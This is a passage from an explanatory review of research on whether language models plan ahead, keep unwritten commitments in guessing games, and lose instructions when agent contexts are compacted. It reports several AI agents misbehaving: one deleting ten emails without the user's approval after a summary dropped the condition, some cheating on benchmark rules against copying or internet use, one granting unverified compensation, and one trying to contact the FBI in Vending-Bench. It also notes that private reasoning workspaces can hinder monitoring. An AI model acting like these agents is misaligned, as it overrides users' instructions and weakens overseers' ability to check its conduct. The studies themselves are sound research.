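A model can also rhyme by improvising, writing the line word by word and picking a rhyme only at the end. In *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models*, Nainani, Watts and colleagues (2025) gave the carrot line to Gemma 2 2B, a Google model with about 2 billion weights. The model continued, "A tasty treat, a crunchy habit."

The study counted a feature as part of a plan only if it promoted a particular later word, and if suppressing it removed that word and changed the next token and at least one other token before it. No feature met these criteria. The features that promoted "habit" mattered only at the last step. The model seems to have reached "habit" by combining cues about sound with cues about compulsion, such as "had to grab".

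Hanna and Ameisen found something similar in five Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 14 billion weights. Features that mark the approaching end of the second line make the network attend back to the end of the first line and copy its rhyme features. The 14B model found an exact rhyme for about 60 percent of first lines.

They also tested whether the models prepare for the rhyme. At the end of the first line, they suppressed the features for its rhyme and boosted those for a different one. The larger models then switched to the new rhyme about 40 percent of the time, and the words in the middle of the line changed too. Next, they removed the last word and had the steered model complete either its original line or its new one. It produced the new rhyme about equally often either way, so the changed words hadn't made that rhyme more likely. The models therefore showed forward planning but little or no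 backward planning.

In a small minority of couplets, the 14B model had a feature for a specific word, such as "night", before it wrote a phrase like "in the night". When Hanna and Ameisen added such features while the model continued children's stories, it sometimes wrote the whole phrase. The model therefore seems able to prepare a few words ahead, though it rarely does.

### A rhyme that is present but unused

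Maar and colleagues tested 23 models with 1 to 32 billion weights and reached a much bolder conclusion, calling implicit planning "a universal mechanism". They computed steering vectors for ten groups of rhyming words and added them at a single token. Without steering, for example, Gemma 2 9B followed a line ending in "wing" with "Soaring above where true joy will sing". When steered towards words that rhyme with "night", it wrote "Soaring above bathed in a golden light".

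Steering at the last word of the first line worked in all the models. But that word sets the rhyme, so changing its activations is much like changing the word itself. It would also work on a model that improvised, choosing its rhyme only at the end of the second line. The line break is a better place to test for a plan, because the rhyme is represented there only if the network copies it before the new line begins. Steering there had a pronounced effect only in Gemma 2 9B and Gemma 3 27B.

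They tested the middle of the line separately, by deleting the first line and the last word of the second and having the model fill in the missing word. Every model restored the original rhyme more often than chance, which suggests that the line led up to it. The topic could also explain this. First lines that end in "night" or "light" are probably often about darkness and light, and a second line on the same topic will tend to end in such words even without planning. An average over those lines would include the topic as well as the sound. Hanna and Ameisen steered with features for sounds, which may be why they found so little preparation.

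Ma and Rui (2026), in *Where's the Plan?*, compared what a probe can read at the line break with what the model uses there. They tested 14 models from the Qwen3, Gemma 3 and Llama 3 families, the largest with 70 billion weights. On ordinary text, probes predicted the eighth token ahead no better than word frequencies did. On couplets, where the rhyme came about eight tokens after the line break, probes at the break did far better in the largest model of each family.

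Patching gave very different results. The table shows how often the model switched to the other prompt's rhyme when Ma and Rui replaced the activations in all layers at one token.

| Model | Patch at the last word of the first line | Patch at the line break |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 32B | 76% | 1% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 75% | 2% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 90% | 0% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 85% | 67% |

Patching at the line break switched no more than 7 percent of the rhymes in any of the 13 models other than Gemma 3 27B. These models can have the rhyme in their activations at the line break without using it, because later tokens attend directly to the rhyming word. In Gemma 3 27B, patching single layers at the last word stops working around layer 30, where patching at the line break starts to work. Five attention heads do most of the copying from the last word to the line break. Patching only the path through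 these heads switched 57 percent of the rhymes, compared with 63 percent for replacing the whole row at the best single layer.

The patching results come from only five pairs of prompts, and the rate at the best layer ranged from 40 to 90 percent across pairs. The size of the effect in Gemma 3 27B is therefore uncertain, but the contrast with the other models is clear. Ma and Rui counted only the final rhyme, so their result doesn't show whether the words before it led up to it.

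### Why the rhyme studies disagree

Much of the disagreement comes from where the researchers intervened. Maar and colleagues base their claim of a universal mechanism largely on interventions at the last word of the first line, while Ma and Rui base their narrower claim on interventions at the line break. The results agree where the studies overlap, with both finding an effect at the line break in Gemma 3 27B. Ma and Rui didn't test Gemma 2.

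The definitions also differ. A model that has selected the sound "-ight" but not yet a word can pass Maar and colleagues' test. It fails Nainani and colleagues' test, which requires a particular word. Hanna and Ameisen require the words in the middle of the line to change in a way that makes the new rhyme easier to reach.

Feature-based methods may miss some plans. Hanna and Ameisen say that their rule for finding rhyme features misses a fair number of them, so they probably steered with only part of what the model represents. Patching has the opposite problem because it moves everything in a row, which may include things besides the plan that affect the output.

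The models themselves may also differ. Gemma 3 27B copies the rhyme forward but the larger Llama 3.1 70B doesn't, so size alone can't explain the difference. Ma and Rui don't know whether the cause is the design or the training.

"Universal mechanism" is too strong a description of the rhyme results. Steering at the last word would work in any model that rhymes, because the first line has to affect the end of the second for the two to rhyme.

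### Plans that reach a few tokens

Planning one word past the next is easier to demonstrate. After "Someone who handles financial records is", a model has to choose "an" before it writes "accountant". Hanna and Ameisen found that Qwen3 14B chose "an" correctly in more than 80 percent of such cases, while the two smallest models always wrote "a". Suppressing the features for "accountant" and similar words made "an" less likely. When a model had chosen the wrong article, multiplying these features by five often corrected it.

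"An accountant" might be a stock phrase that the network treats as one unit. Hanna and Ameisen reply that the same thing happens with sentences such as "There were 5 dogs but 4 left. Now there is 1", where the number determines the verb. Maar and colleagues steered models between pairs of nouns such as "eye" and "heart", and in all 23 the article shifted with the noun. This result supports their view that implicit planning is widespread better than the rhymes do.

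Computer code gives examples of planning slightly further ahead. Nainani and colleagues asked Gemma 2 2B for code to sort a list of pairs by their second element, and the code it wrote contained "x[1]". A feature promoting "1" was already active eight tokens before that 1, when the model was about to write a comma. When they suppressed this feature, the model closed the bracket instead of writing the comma, and the program failed its test.

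In another, less convincing example, they trace the 2 in a formula for tetrahedral numbers (the number of balls in a triangular pyramid) to a first-layer feature at the word "find" in the prompt. If the prompt says "find the n-th tetrahedral number", the activations at "find" can't depend on the words after it, so they can't contain a plan for this formula. Suppressing the feature changed the program, but it may have done so by disrupting the model's processing of the task.

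### Plans for a whole chain of thought

A plan for a long piece of reasoning would have to reach hundreds or thousands of tokens ahead. In *How Far Ahead Do LLMs Plan?* (2026), Xu, Yu and colleagues looked for such plans in Qwen3 32B and in a 7B model they had trained on the tasks being studied. On 12 sets of problems, they used probes to predict the final answer, the length of the reasoning and the next eight tokens.

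One task was a version of parity, in which the models counted through a sequence to find whether a digit appeared an odd or even number of times. After the second-to-last digit, the probe on the 7B model gave the right answer a probability of 0.51, no better than guessing. After the last digit, the probability was 0.97. For Qwen3 32B, it rose from 0.51 to 0.94. In a task about whether two points lie on the same loop, the probe likewise detected the answer only once the model had written out a complete path or loop.

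From the start, the probes did better than guessing on questions about common sense and general knowledge. But these early predictions were less accurate than the model's answers when it had to reply without reasoning. Xu and colleagues conclude that the activations at that stage contain a rough impression of the answer, not the result of a plan.

The other probes also suggested a short horizon. For the 7B model, the probe's top five predictions included the correct token more than half the time for the next two tokens. Accuracy fell for tokens further ahead, but more slowly on tasks where the reasoning follows a fixed pattern. Early activations generally predicted the length of the reasoning poorly, except on two tasks where it depends mostly on the length of the question.

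These results show that the models don't work out hard answers in advance, which is what we would expect from the theorems about fixed depth. They are weaker evidence about whether the models have plans, because someone can have a plan without knowing how it will turn out. A person about to count the red cars in a car park knows what to do but doesn't know the total. The exact words of a chain of thought also depend on random draws, so even a model with a clear outline couldn't represent all of them beforehand. The activations might contain such an outline in a form that these probes can't read. Xu and colleagues didn't test whether changing the activations would change the reasoning.

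### Intermediate results that the model doesn't write

Between the start of a plan and its end, a model has to keep track of intermediate results. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, which Anthropic published in July 2026, describes a set of representations that seem to help with this. The researchers found them with a tool called the Jacobian lens. For each layer, it estimates how a small change in a token's row would affect the final layer's rows at that token and later ones:

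J_ℓ = average of ∂h_final,t′ / ∂h_ℓ,t

Here h_ℓ,t is the row at layer ℓ and token t, and t′ is the same token or a later one. The average covers 1,000 prompts. Multiplying a row by J_ℓ and applying the network's output stage gives a ranked list of the words that the row makes the model more likely to write, now or later.

When the researchers asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to count to five and introspect deeply, the lens showed "halfway" and "done" as it counted, though neither word was in the prompt or the reply. Only a few words were strongly active at a time. When the researchers suppressed these representations, the model could still write fluently and understand its input, but it struggled with more complex reasoning inside the network. They compare this to global workspace theory, the theory in neuroscience that the brain makes a small selection of information available to many processes at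 once. They take no position on whether models have experiences.

This makes it more plausible that a network can use intermediate results it never writes down, but it isn't evidence of a long plan. The sharing happens within a single forward pass, and the model could recompute "halfway" at each token from the numbers already in the text. The basic form of the lens also finds only concepts that correspond to a single token, and a plan with several steps would rarely fit into one token.

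### How far ahead these plans reach

The longest plans that these interventions have revealed cover about one line of verse or code. In Claude 3.5 Haiku, the representation of "rabbit" was active six tokens ahead and affected the words in between. Gemma 2 9B and Gemma 3 27B use a rhyme stored at the line break, which in Gemma 3 27B is about eight tokens before the rhyming word. The evidence that they prepare the middle of the line is weaker. Gemma 2 2B planned eight tokens ahead in code but improvised its couplet. For Qwen3 14B, there is good evidence only for planning the word after next, and occasionally a short phrase. None of these interventions has shown a plan that spans a whole chain of thought.

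Newer models may plan further ahead. The myopia gap, the article test and the probes at the line break all gave stronger results in larger models, and most of the models in these studies are small by current standards. Hanna and Ameisen suggest that the usual training on existing text does little to encourage planning. If the model fails to predict "an", the training text supplies it anyway, and the next prediction starts from the correct word. In reinforcement learning, the model has to continue from its own mistakes, so preparing for later words should help more.

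## Tests of commitments that are never written down

When a model prepares a rhyme in its activations, the rhyme appears in the text a few tokens later. Hosting a guessing game is harder, because the host must choose an answer, keep it out of the conversation and stick to it for many turns. Several research groups have tested whether language models can do this.

### Thinking of a number

Huang, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *On the Failure of Latent State Persistence in Large Language Models*, told 17 models to think of a whole number from 1 to 10 without revealing it. In the transcript, the model then claims to have done so. In separate runs, the researchers next asked whether the number was 1, 2 and so on, 200 times for each number.

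Suppose a model picks a number before the question comes and answers honestly. It then says "yes" to question i only in the runs where it picked i, so the probabilities of "yes" have to add up to 1:

P(yes to 1) + … + P(yes to 10) = P(picked 1) + … + P(picked 10) = 1

For 11 of the 17 models the sum was below 0.05, because they answered "no" almost every time. Three more were well below 1 (o3-mini at 0.205, Llama 3.1 70B at 0.465 and DeepSeek-R1 at 0.64), and the last three were close to 1 (Llama 3.1 8B at 0.98, the August 2024 version of GPT-4o at 1.085 and Llama 3.1 405B at 1.195). The models' "yes" answers were mostly to 7, which is also people's favourite. Huang and colleagues think the models simply judge how likely a guess is to be right, and "no" is the safe answer because nine guesses in ten are wrong.

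A sum near 1 doesn't show that a model has picked a number, since a program that answered "yes" to each of ten questions 10% of the time would also score 1. The August version of GPT-4o scored 1.085 with ten numbers to choose from, but 2.18 with three and 0.08 with twenty. Two other versions of GPT-4o scored 0 with ten. The score seems to depend mostly on how readily a model answers "yes".

A more basic problem is that the text before the question, and therefore the model's state, is the same in every run. If the model has picked a number at all, it has picked the same one every time, so it should always say "yes" to that number and never to any other.

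One model, the August GPT-4o, answered nearly as a player who always picks 7 would. Temperature controls how often the software draws less probable tokens, and at 0 it always takes the most probable one. At a temperature of 0.1, the model said "yes" to 7 in 89.5 percent of runs, to 6 in 8.5 percent, to 8 in 0.5 percent, and never to any other number. We can't tell from these answers whether the network had selected 7 before the question or only rated it as plausible when asked.

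### Twenty Questions and a number trick

Huang and colleagues' second experiment resembles Twenty Questions. GPT-4o and the smaller GPT-4o-mini had to think of an object and answer up to 250 questions comparing it with other objects, such as whether it was heavier than an elephant. A run failed once no object could fit all the answers. GPT-4o-mini failed in all 200 runs, after 41 questions on average, while GPT-4o reached the end without failing in 13.5 percent of its runs.

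Ordinary mistakes in comparing objects are a likelier cause of the contradictions than the lack of an object in mind, which Huang and colleagues mainly blame. In their control experiment, the prompt named the object at every step and listed the correct rankings by weight, size and other properties, but GPT-4o still reached the end in only 27.5 percent of runs. Most of the contradictions therefore happened even when the model had nothing to remember.

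The third experiment uses a magic trick. The model thinks of four numbers and repeats them, so 3, 8, 5, 2 becomes 3, 8, 5, 2, 3, 8, 5, 2. It moves a few numbers from the front to the end, then puts the first three somewhere in the middle. Whatever the numbers were, the row now begins and ends with the same one. The model sets the first number aside, and the remaining steps eliminate all the others except its match. When asked for both numbers at the end, it should give the same number twice.

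Without written reasoning, the answers matched in 0 to 26 percent of 150 runs, depending on the model. Among models that reason in writing, DeepSeek-R1 got all 150 right, o3-mini 97 percent and o4-mini only 36 percent. But the trick works for any four numbers, so a reasoning model can make them up at the last turn, carry out the steps and pass. A model that recognized that the answers always match could say "7" twice. The experiment therefore measures whether a model can do the steps, with or without writing, and gives little evidence about whether it had chosen any numbers at the start.

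### Choices that seem to drift

*Probing the Lack of Stable Internal Beliefs in LLMs* (Luo, Xu and colleagues, 2026) follows a model's apparent choice through a whole game. The model secretly picks one of ten items, and a second model asks yes-or-no questions. After each turn, the researchers copy the conversation and ask in the copy which item the model picked, so the original game continues without that question.

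GPT-4o's answer changed on 43 percent of turns when the items were numbers and on 23 percent when they were objects and other entities. With every model, the answer changed at least once in almost every game. Most of the models ran at temperature 0, so random sampling can't be the main explanation. If the model recomputes its favourite from the text each turn, the favourite can change just because the text has grown.

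Luo and colleagues describe this as a drifting belief. Shkolnikov (2026), in *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms*, objects that the question changes the model's state by adding text, so the answer shows what the model favours after reading the question, not what it believed before. He gave Gemma 4 26B and Qwen 3.6 27B ten numbered options and told them to choose one secretly and reply only "DONE". Their later answers were spread over all ten options.

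He then added a line to the context stating which option was the secret. The models assigned about 99.9 percent of the probability to that option, and the drift almost disappeared. In another version, he had the software draw an answer at random and left it in the conversation history, and the models later preferred that answer about 99 percent of the time. So these models keep to a choice reliably once it is in the context.

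### What the Hangman proof excludes

In Hangman, the host thinks of a word and shows a blank for each letter, and the player guesses letters. *LLMs Can't Play Hangman* (Baldelli, Parviz and colleagues, 2026) defines a wider class of games called private state interactive tasks. In these tasks, the assistant privately chooses a secret from a set at the start. A fixed rule then determines each reply from the secret, the visible conversation so far and the user's latest message.

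Their model of a standard chatbot has access only to what the user can see. Its reply y_t depends on the visible history H and the latest message x_t, possibly with some randomness:

y_t ~ π( · | H_(t−1), x_t)

They claim to prove that no such chatbot can guarantee both secrecy and consistency. Secrecy means that more than one secret fits the visible history until the game reveals the answer. Consistency means that every reply follows the rule for one fixed secret.

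To prove this, suppose the screen shows six blanks, and both "galaxy" and "jungle" are still possible. The player asks for an A. If the secret is "galaxy", the host must fill in the second and fourth blanks, and if it is "jungle", the host must say there is no A. But the visible text is the same in both cases, so the chatbot gives each reply with the same probability in both and can't be certain to answer correctly in both.

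This assumes that either word could be the secret behind the same visible text. But a host that always picks "planet" can work out every reply from the visible text and always follows the rule for "planet", while the blanks still fit many other words. This host meets both definitions, so the theorem is false as stated. Baldelli and colleagues themselves mention that a model that always takes the most probable token would arrive at a single secret for a fixed prompt.

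The proof excludes a secret that someone draws at random and then leaves out of the text. A language model can make a random choice only when the software draws a token, so if no token records the choice, the model hasn't made one. If the model writes the choice in its hidden reasoning and the software deletes that reasoning, nothing that remains depends on the choice. This seems to have happened when the researchers played with Gemini 3 in November 2025. The summary of its reasoning showed it choosing "GALAXY" on the first turn. On the next turn the word was "JUNGLE", and Gemini told the player there was no A.

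The architecture allows a model to keep a recomputable choice, meaning one determined by a fixed function of the visible text. The network could compute the word "planet" while reading the request, store it in the cached keys and values, and use it ten turns later, much as Gemma 3 27B carries a rhyme to the line break. If the server deleted the cache, the network would recompute the same word from the text.

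Such a choice can even vary from game to game. The wording of the model's first reply depends partly on random draws and stays in the transcript, so a network could in principle choose one secret after opening with "Great!" and another after opening with "Sure!". Shkolnikov prevented this by making every first reply "DONE". Such a secret would be less safe than a person's, though, because anyone with the same model and the transcript could recompute it.

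### Structure or training

Baldelli and colleagues had language models host four turns of Hangman, then split the conversation into branches. In one branch, the model revealed its word. In the others, it said yes or no to each of five words that fit the game so far, including the revealed one. It passed if it confirmed only the revealed word and hadn't given it away earlier. The table shows the percentage of 50 games that each model passed.

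| What the model can read | GPT-OSS 20B | GPT-OSS 120B | Qwen3 32B | Qwen3 235B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only the visible conversation | 2 | 12 | 4 | 12 |
| Also its reasoning from earlier turns | 94 | 82 | 94 | 98 |
| Also private notes that it updates when it decides to | 50 | 72 | 12 | 78 |
| Also private notes that the software makes it update every turn | 76 | 98 | 92 | 100 |

They also tried four existing memory systems that store facts from a conversation and look them up later. These scored between 0 and 14 percent. The entries stored for one game included the rules and the player's guesses but not the secret word, which never appeared in the conversation.

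In a second game, each model played a patient with a hidden illness. When the four models had only the visible conversation to work from, they passed between 2 and 26 percent of games. Notes updated every turn raised GPT-OSS 120B's pass rate from 26 to 96 percent, but Qwen3 32B's only from 12 to 18 percent. Qwen3 32B often revealed the illness, so lost memory wasn't its only problem.

The setup partly explains the scores in the first row of the table, because no training could make a model recover a word that it drew at random and the software then deleted. But training could teach a model to choose a word it can recompute and to answer accordingly, which would be enough to pass. GPT-OSS 120B had an obvious candidate, since it revealed "planet" far more often than any other word, yet it passed only 12 percent of games.

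Training on ordinary text probably makes this kind of consistency less likely. In a transcript of a guessing game, the secret word usually doesn't appear until the end. Until then, a network that predicts the text well should assign some probability to every word that fits, because the text so far doesn't reveal which one the host had in mind.

Luo and colleagues have some direct evidence that training matters. They trained Qwen-2.5-14B further to keep its answers about the secret close to its first one. The share of turns on which its answer changed fell from 37 to 14 percent, with no change to the network's design. But the answer still changed at least once in 95 percent of games, and the model's visible answers contradicted each other in every game, as they had before.

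Huang and colleagues call the failure to keep an unwritten choice a fundamental architectural problem. They are right about random choices, but their number game can't show that the problem is fundamental to the architecture for choices a model can recompute. In that game, different versions of GPT-4o scored anywhere from 0 to about 1, and the best of them behaved almost as if it had a fixed number.

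### Keeping the hidden reasoning

Whether a reasoning model can host Hangman depends largely on the software around it. GPT-OSS 20B went from 2 to 94 percent with the same weights, only because the software stopped deleting its reasoning between turns. Keeping the reasoning makes the context longer. Private notes usually took up fewer than 100 tokens, while the saved reasoning took up about ten times as many.

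According to Baldelli and colleagues, standard chat interfaces discarded a model's reasoning between turns in late 2025. When the researchers tried ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude in November 2025, all three claimed to have a word in mind and answered the first guess. When asked directly, all three acknowledged that the word wasn't written anywhere they could see. Providers can change what they keep at any time without retraining a model, so anyone testing for hidden commitments has to record what the system keeps between turns.

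Once the software keeps the model's reasoning, the secret is written down again, and only the player can't see it. The provider can read it if someone sets up monitoring. Baldelli and colleagues warn that without monitoring, a private workspace makes a model's reasoning harder to examine.

### Which information disappears

An amnesic patient who gets distracted forgets things said a minute ago, but the models in these tests kept all of the visible conversation. They lost anything that depended on a random draw no longer in the text, and they lost it when the software deleted their reasoning at the end of the turn. No similar loss happens between tokens.

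An agent's assignment is normally written in its context, like the secret that Shkolnikov's models kept to 99.9 percent of the time, so the tests don't support Huang and colleagues' suggestion that agents drift from their goals because they lack a hidden state. The tests are more relevant to plans that a model makes in reasoning that the software later deletes. If the model picked one of several equally good plans at random, it may start on another at the next turn, as may have happened in the 8-puzzle test without notes between moves. But if the situation clearly favours one plan, the model can work it out again on every turn without storing it.

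## Tasks longer than the context window

An agent that works on one task for several hours can produce hundreds of thousands of tokens, more than many context windows hold. Most coding agents handle this by compaction, in which the software replaces the history with a summary and the agent continues from there. In the guessing games, the models lost only information that wasn't in the visible conversation. Compaction can also remove what the user wrote in the conversation, including parts of the assignment.

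### How an agent continues from a summary

*CompactionRL* (Li, Hou and colleagues, 2026) describes a typical version of the procedure. In one of its set-ups, the agent can read at most 80,000 tokens at once.

1. The software keeps count of the tokens in the context. When fewer than 10,240 of the 80,000 are left, it starts a compaction.
2. It adds an instruction to the end of the context that asks for a summary of everything needed to continue.
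3. The model writes the summary.
4. The software builds a new context from the system prompt, the summary and the last two turns, which it copies word for word.
5. The agent carries on until the new context is nearly full, and the process repeats.

Li and colleagues allow three compactions per task, so the agent can use up to 320,000 tokens in total. The second summary is based on the first, not on the deleted history, so anything missing from the first usually stays missing.

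Suppose a user asks an agent to remove all calls to an old function from one file, a.py, and to leave b.py alone. The summary has to preserve five kinds of information:

| What must survive | Example | What may happen without it |
|---|---|---|
| The goal | Remove the calls from a.py | The agent finishes some other task |
| Constraints | Leave b.py alone | It edits b.py too |
| Progress | a.py is done but untested | It goes through a.py again |
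| Failed attempts | The usual test command crashes | It runs the same command again |
| The next step | Run the tests another way | It has to work out what to do |

The agent can often work out its progress by looking at the files, then use that progress and the goal to work out the next step. But it can't recover the user's instruction to leave b.py alone, because nothing in that file shows it.

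Some systems copy the user's original request into every new context, while others rely on the summary to include it. Agents may also keep notes on disk.

Real summaries fall short of the perfect ones in Brösamle and Eckstein's proof. *Slipstream* (Chen, Pan and colleagues, 2026) gives examples. One agent had an assignment much like the one in the table. Its summary recorded this as an instruction to remove the function everywhere, so the agent also changed the second file and the tests failed. Another agent was checking three possible answers to a research question. Its summary left out the correct one, Tom, whom the agent had already partly verified, and the agent never went back to him.

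Chen and colleagues found that omissions caused about 90 percent of such failures on their coding and web research tasks. They propose letting the agent keep working with its full history while another process writes the summary. Another model, the judge, then checks whether the summary contains what the agent used in the meantime. This raised accuracy by up to 8.8 percentage points over ordinary compaction. The method works because most errors show up quickly. In web research, 97 percent appeared in the agent's next step. In coding, 60 percent did, and 88 percent appeared within three steps. The judge would miss an omission that matters only an hour later.

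### Lost information and ignored information

An agent can also make mistakes when the information it needs is still in its context. Chen and colleagues cite studies in which accuracy fell by 14 to 85 percent as the text got longer, even though the text still contained everything relevant.

*Remember When It Matters* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a paper from Meta, calls the problem "behavioral state decay". An agent may note a requirement early on and later violate it while fixing an unrelated bug, or see a command fail and soon try almost the same command again. The term covers both information that has dropped out of the context and information that is still there but no longer affects what the agent does. A better summary can prevent failures caused by lost information, but adding more text may make the second kind worse.

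Their remedy is a second model, the memory agent, which runs alongside the working agent without changing it. At fixed intervals, it reads the task description and the most recent steps, then updates a store with three parts: stable facts, such as requirements and file paths; attempts and their results; and a private record of progress and open problems, which the working agent never sees. It then either adds a short reminder to the working agent's next input or leaves that input unchanged.

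With Claude Opus 4.6 as the memory agent, Claude Sonnet 4.5's score rose from 37.6 to 45.9 percent on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of command-line tasks, and from 55.0 to 61.8 percent on τ²-Bench, where agents serve customers under a company's rules.

Part of this gain may come from having a stronger model review Sonnet's work. When Opus 4.6 filled both roles, the gains were only 2.4 and 2.5 points. But the store and the timing of reminders also mattered. According to The Decoder's *Meta AI uses a second AI agent as a memory coach*, a news report on the paper, a version that gave advice without a store helped in some areas and did harm in others. Showing the working agent the entire store at every step was worse than selective reminders, as we'd expect if an agent can fail to use information it has been shown.

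One airline test appears to show the second kind of failure. A customer claimed to have Gold status, but the working agent's tool identified him as an ordinary customer. Without the memory agent, the working agent granted him compensation anyway. When the memory agent was added, it reminded the working agent to rely on the verified data.

We can't tell from the benchmark gains how common each kind of failure is, because a reminder can either restore a lost fact or draw attention to one that is still in the context. Adding a second model also doesn't always help. The Decoder reports that an untrained Qwen3.5-27B made results worse as the memory agent, and that training fixed this.

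### Vending-Bench and the full window

*Vending-Bench* (Backlund and Petersson, 2025) tested whether agents break down when their context fills up. Models ran a simulated vending machine, starting with $500 and paying a daily fee of $2. They had to order goods by email, restock the machine and set prices. At each step, a model could read only the last 30,000 tokens of its history, though it could also save notes in a scratchpad and two databases. A run lasted up to 2,000 messages and typically used about 25 million tokens.

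Claude 3.5 Sonnet did best, finishing with an average net worth of $2,218. OpenAI's o3-mini averaged $907, and a single human participant reached $844. But results varied widely between runs of the same model. In its shortest run, Sonnet tried to stock goods that hadn't arrived yet, then announced that the business was closing. When the simulation kept charging the daily fee, Sonnet tried to contact the FBI.

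Backlund and Petersson found no clear correlation between when a run went wrong and when the context became full, and concluded that memory limits didn't cause the breakdowns. This evidence is weaker than it sounds, because a missing fact could cause trouble long after the window first filled up. If about half of the 2,000 messages came from the model, it read an average of about 25,000 tokens for each one, so the window must have been nearly full for most of the run. The Decoder reported that the breakdowns occurred regardless of window size. That is better evidence, but Backlund and Petersson varied the set-up only for the small model GPT-4o mini.

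Keeping notes wasn't enough to solve the problem. Sonnet wrote long summaries in its scratchpad every day but never retrieved any of them. Writing them may still have helped, as a chain of thought does.

These results are from older models, and the benchmark has since become harder. The original stopped after a fixed number of messages, and the longest-lasting model, o3-mini, reached day 222. Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2* describes a version that runs for a full simulated year and adds complications such as dishonest suppliers. In another version, the Arena, several agents compete, each with one machine. Both mainly measure how much money an agent makes, and as *AutoVend* (2026) points out, it is hard to tell from a final result why an agent succeeded or failed. A low balance could come from a lost order, an ignored email or a bad price.

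### Good scores with missing rules

An agent can also lose part of its instructions without scoring lower. In *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly*, Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026) ran agents on three benchmarks that involved reproducing research papers, rebuilding existing programs or training small language models. They forced compaction at thresholds between 160,000 and 380,000 tokens.

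Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which both have windows of about a million tokens, each scored about the same at every threshold. GPT-5.4 averaged 15 compactions per run at the lowest threshold and two at the highest. GPT-5.3-Codex, an older model with a smaller window, was more sensitive to the threshold. On the research papers, it scored about 0.60 with a threshold of 260,000 tokens or more, but only 0.38 at 160,000.

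On the program-building tasks, the researchers also checked the summaries for the assignment's three rules against cheating: don't copy the reference program, don't use the internet, and write an original implementation. The first summary left out an average of 0.92 rules, the tenth 1.93 and the thirtieth 2.65, even though the software's instructions explicitly called for constraints that should persist.

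The average combines models that differ widely. Claude Opus 4.6 left out 0.51 rules per summary, GPT-5.4 1.76 and GPT-5.3-Codex 2.73. Some of the rise from the first summary to the tenth may also come from a change in the mix of models. At the lowest threshold, Opus averaged about five compactions per run and GPT-5.3-Codex almost 28, so most of the late summaries must come from the models that drop the most rules.

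An agent can lose track of its rules and still score well because the benchmarks test only the finished program. An agent that has lost its history can still read the files it has written. Those files don't mention that the internet is off limits, but the tests don't check whether the agent obeyed that rule. Salle and colleagues call such benchmarks compaction-friendly.

Real users add instructions as they go, and these often exist only in the conversation. Salle and colleagues looked at 44 recorded coding sessions in which users had given 269 constraints before a compaction. The compaction summaries kept 81 percent of the constraints. They lost only 6 percent of those about what to build, but 36 percent of those about how to work and 37 percent of those about what to leave alone.

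An agent doesn't necessarily break a rule that is missing from its summary. Some agents in the program-building tests cheated, but they started before the first compaction, so the missing rules can't explain why they began. *Lost in Context Compaction* (2026) reports a clearer case of changed behaviour. The user asked an agent to suggest emails for deletion and added, "Don't act until I tell you to". The agent complied at first. The summary then omitted this condition and described the task as deleting promotional and spam emails. When the user told the agent to continue, it deleted ten emails without approval.

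On one of that study's test sets, summaries retained at most 28.6 percent of such side constraints. In the recorded sessions, by contrast, every common category survived more than 60 percent of the time. The two studies used different constraints and summarisers, so neither figure is a general retention rate.

Copying the original assignment word for word into each new context would protect the three rules against cheating. It wouldn't protect a condition the user added halfway through unless the software also copied the later messages. Saving everything to disk didn't help in Salle and colleagues' tests. On the research papers, the two newer models scored about the same with a complete copy of the history available, and GPT-5.3-Codex fell from 0.38 to about 0.24. These tests covered only three papers, with two runs per paper and setting, so small effects could easily have gone unnoticed.

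Scores also fall sharply when a task requires all the details. Salle and colleagues cite an agent built on GPT-5 that used compaction and scored 70.5 on a web research benchmark, but 0.1 on a task whose answer depends on almost every line of the input.

### Losing the place in a task

A summary can contain the right facts and still leave an agent unsure of what to do next. In *Towards Reliable Context Compression for Long-Horizon Agents*, Min, Wu and colleagues (2026) studied this problem in AppWorld, a benchmark in which agents use simulated apps. An agent can look up most lost information again, so replacing its context with a summary should do little harm if missing facts are the only problem.

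The study compared summaries with truncation, which keeps the most recent text and deletes the rest. With budgets of 16,000, 8,000 and 4,000 tokens, truncation did as well as summaries or slightly better. Summaries did better only at the smallest budget, below 4,000 tokens, with a success rate of 72.8 percent against 42.2 percent for truncation. Both methods did worse than keeping the full history.

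The researchers then looked at individual decisions. They stopped the agent at a recorded point, gave it different versions of its past and sampled 24 possible next actions for each version. They compared the resulting probabilities with those under the full history, using the total variation distance:

distance = ½ Σ |P(action) − Q(action)|

Here P and Q are the probabilities of an action under the two versions. The distance is 0 if P and Q are equal for every action and 1 if the two versions never lead to the same action. The table shows the averages, corrected for sampling noise.

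| What the agent reads | Distance from its behaviour with the full history |
|---|---|
| The previous summary, plus the newer steps word for word | 0.149 |
| An updated summary that includes the newer steps | 0.233 |
| The previous summary, without the newer steps | 0.289 |

Leaving out the newer steps increases the distance by 0.140, and summarising them instead reduces that increase by 0.056. By this measure, a summary preserves only about 40 percent of the newer steps' effect on the next action.

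Another test measured how often the agent ended the task when it should have. With a budget of 2,000 tokens, it did so in 45 percent of samples when it read a summary, 67 percent with the full history and 77 percent with truncation. Min and colleagues take the low rate with summaries as a sign that the agent can't tell it is done. The comparison with truncation is harder to interpret, since an agent that has lost most of its history might also stop too readily.

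In a third test, the agent continued from 590 compaction points both with and without the new summary. With the summary, it made about 11 more blocked or failed actions per 100 on its first move. From the second move on, it also repeated more of its earlier requests.

Min and colleagues call this "execution-state mislocalization", meaning that the agent loses its place in the task. In a list of actions and results, the order shows what happened last. A summary turns that list into a description of what the agent has done and plans to do, so the most recent event may no longer stand out. Their tests used only one model, MiniMax-M3, and they acknowledge that the results don't fully separate this explanation from missing or distorted information.

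### When a plan becomes a fact

Compaction can also add information, because the model writing the summary often has to state decisions and next steps. The agent then reads these alongside its tool results. Min and Chen (2026), in *Prune the Summary, Not the History*, collected 29 compaction prompts from widely used agent systems and found that 21 include a request for decisions or remaining work.

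In one AppWorld task, a user wanted to reply to a friend with movie titles "as per their request". The summary listed sending the friend the comma-separated movie list as the next step. The agent sent every title it had found, including those the friend hadn't asked for. The model had made up this plan while summarising, but nothing in the new context distinguished it from an established fact. An agent can drift from its assigned goal this way while carrying out what looks like the next step.

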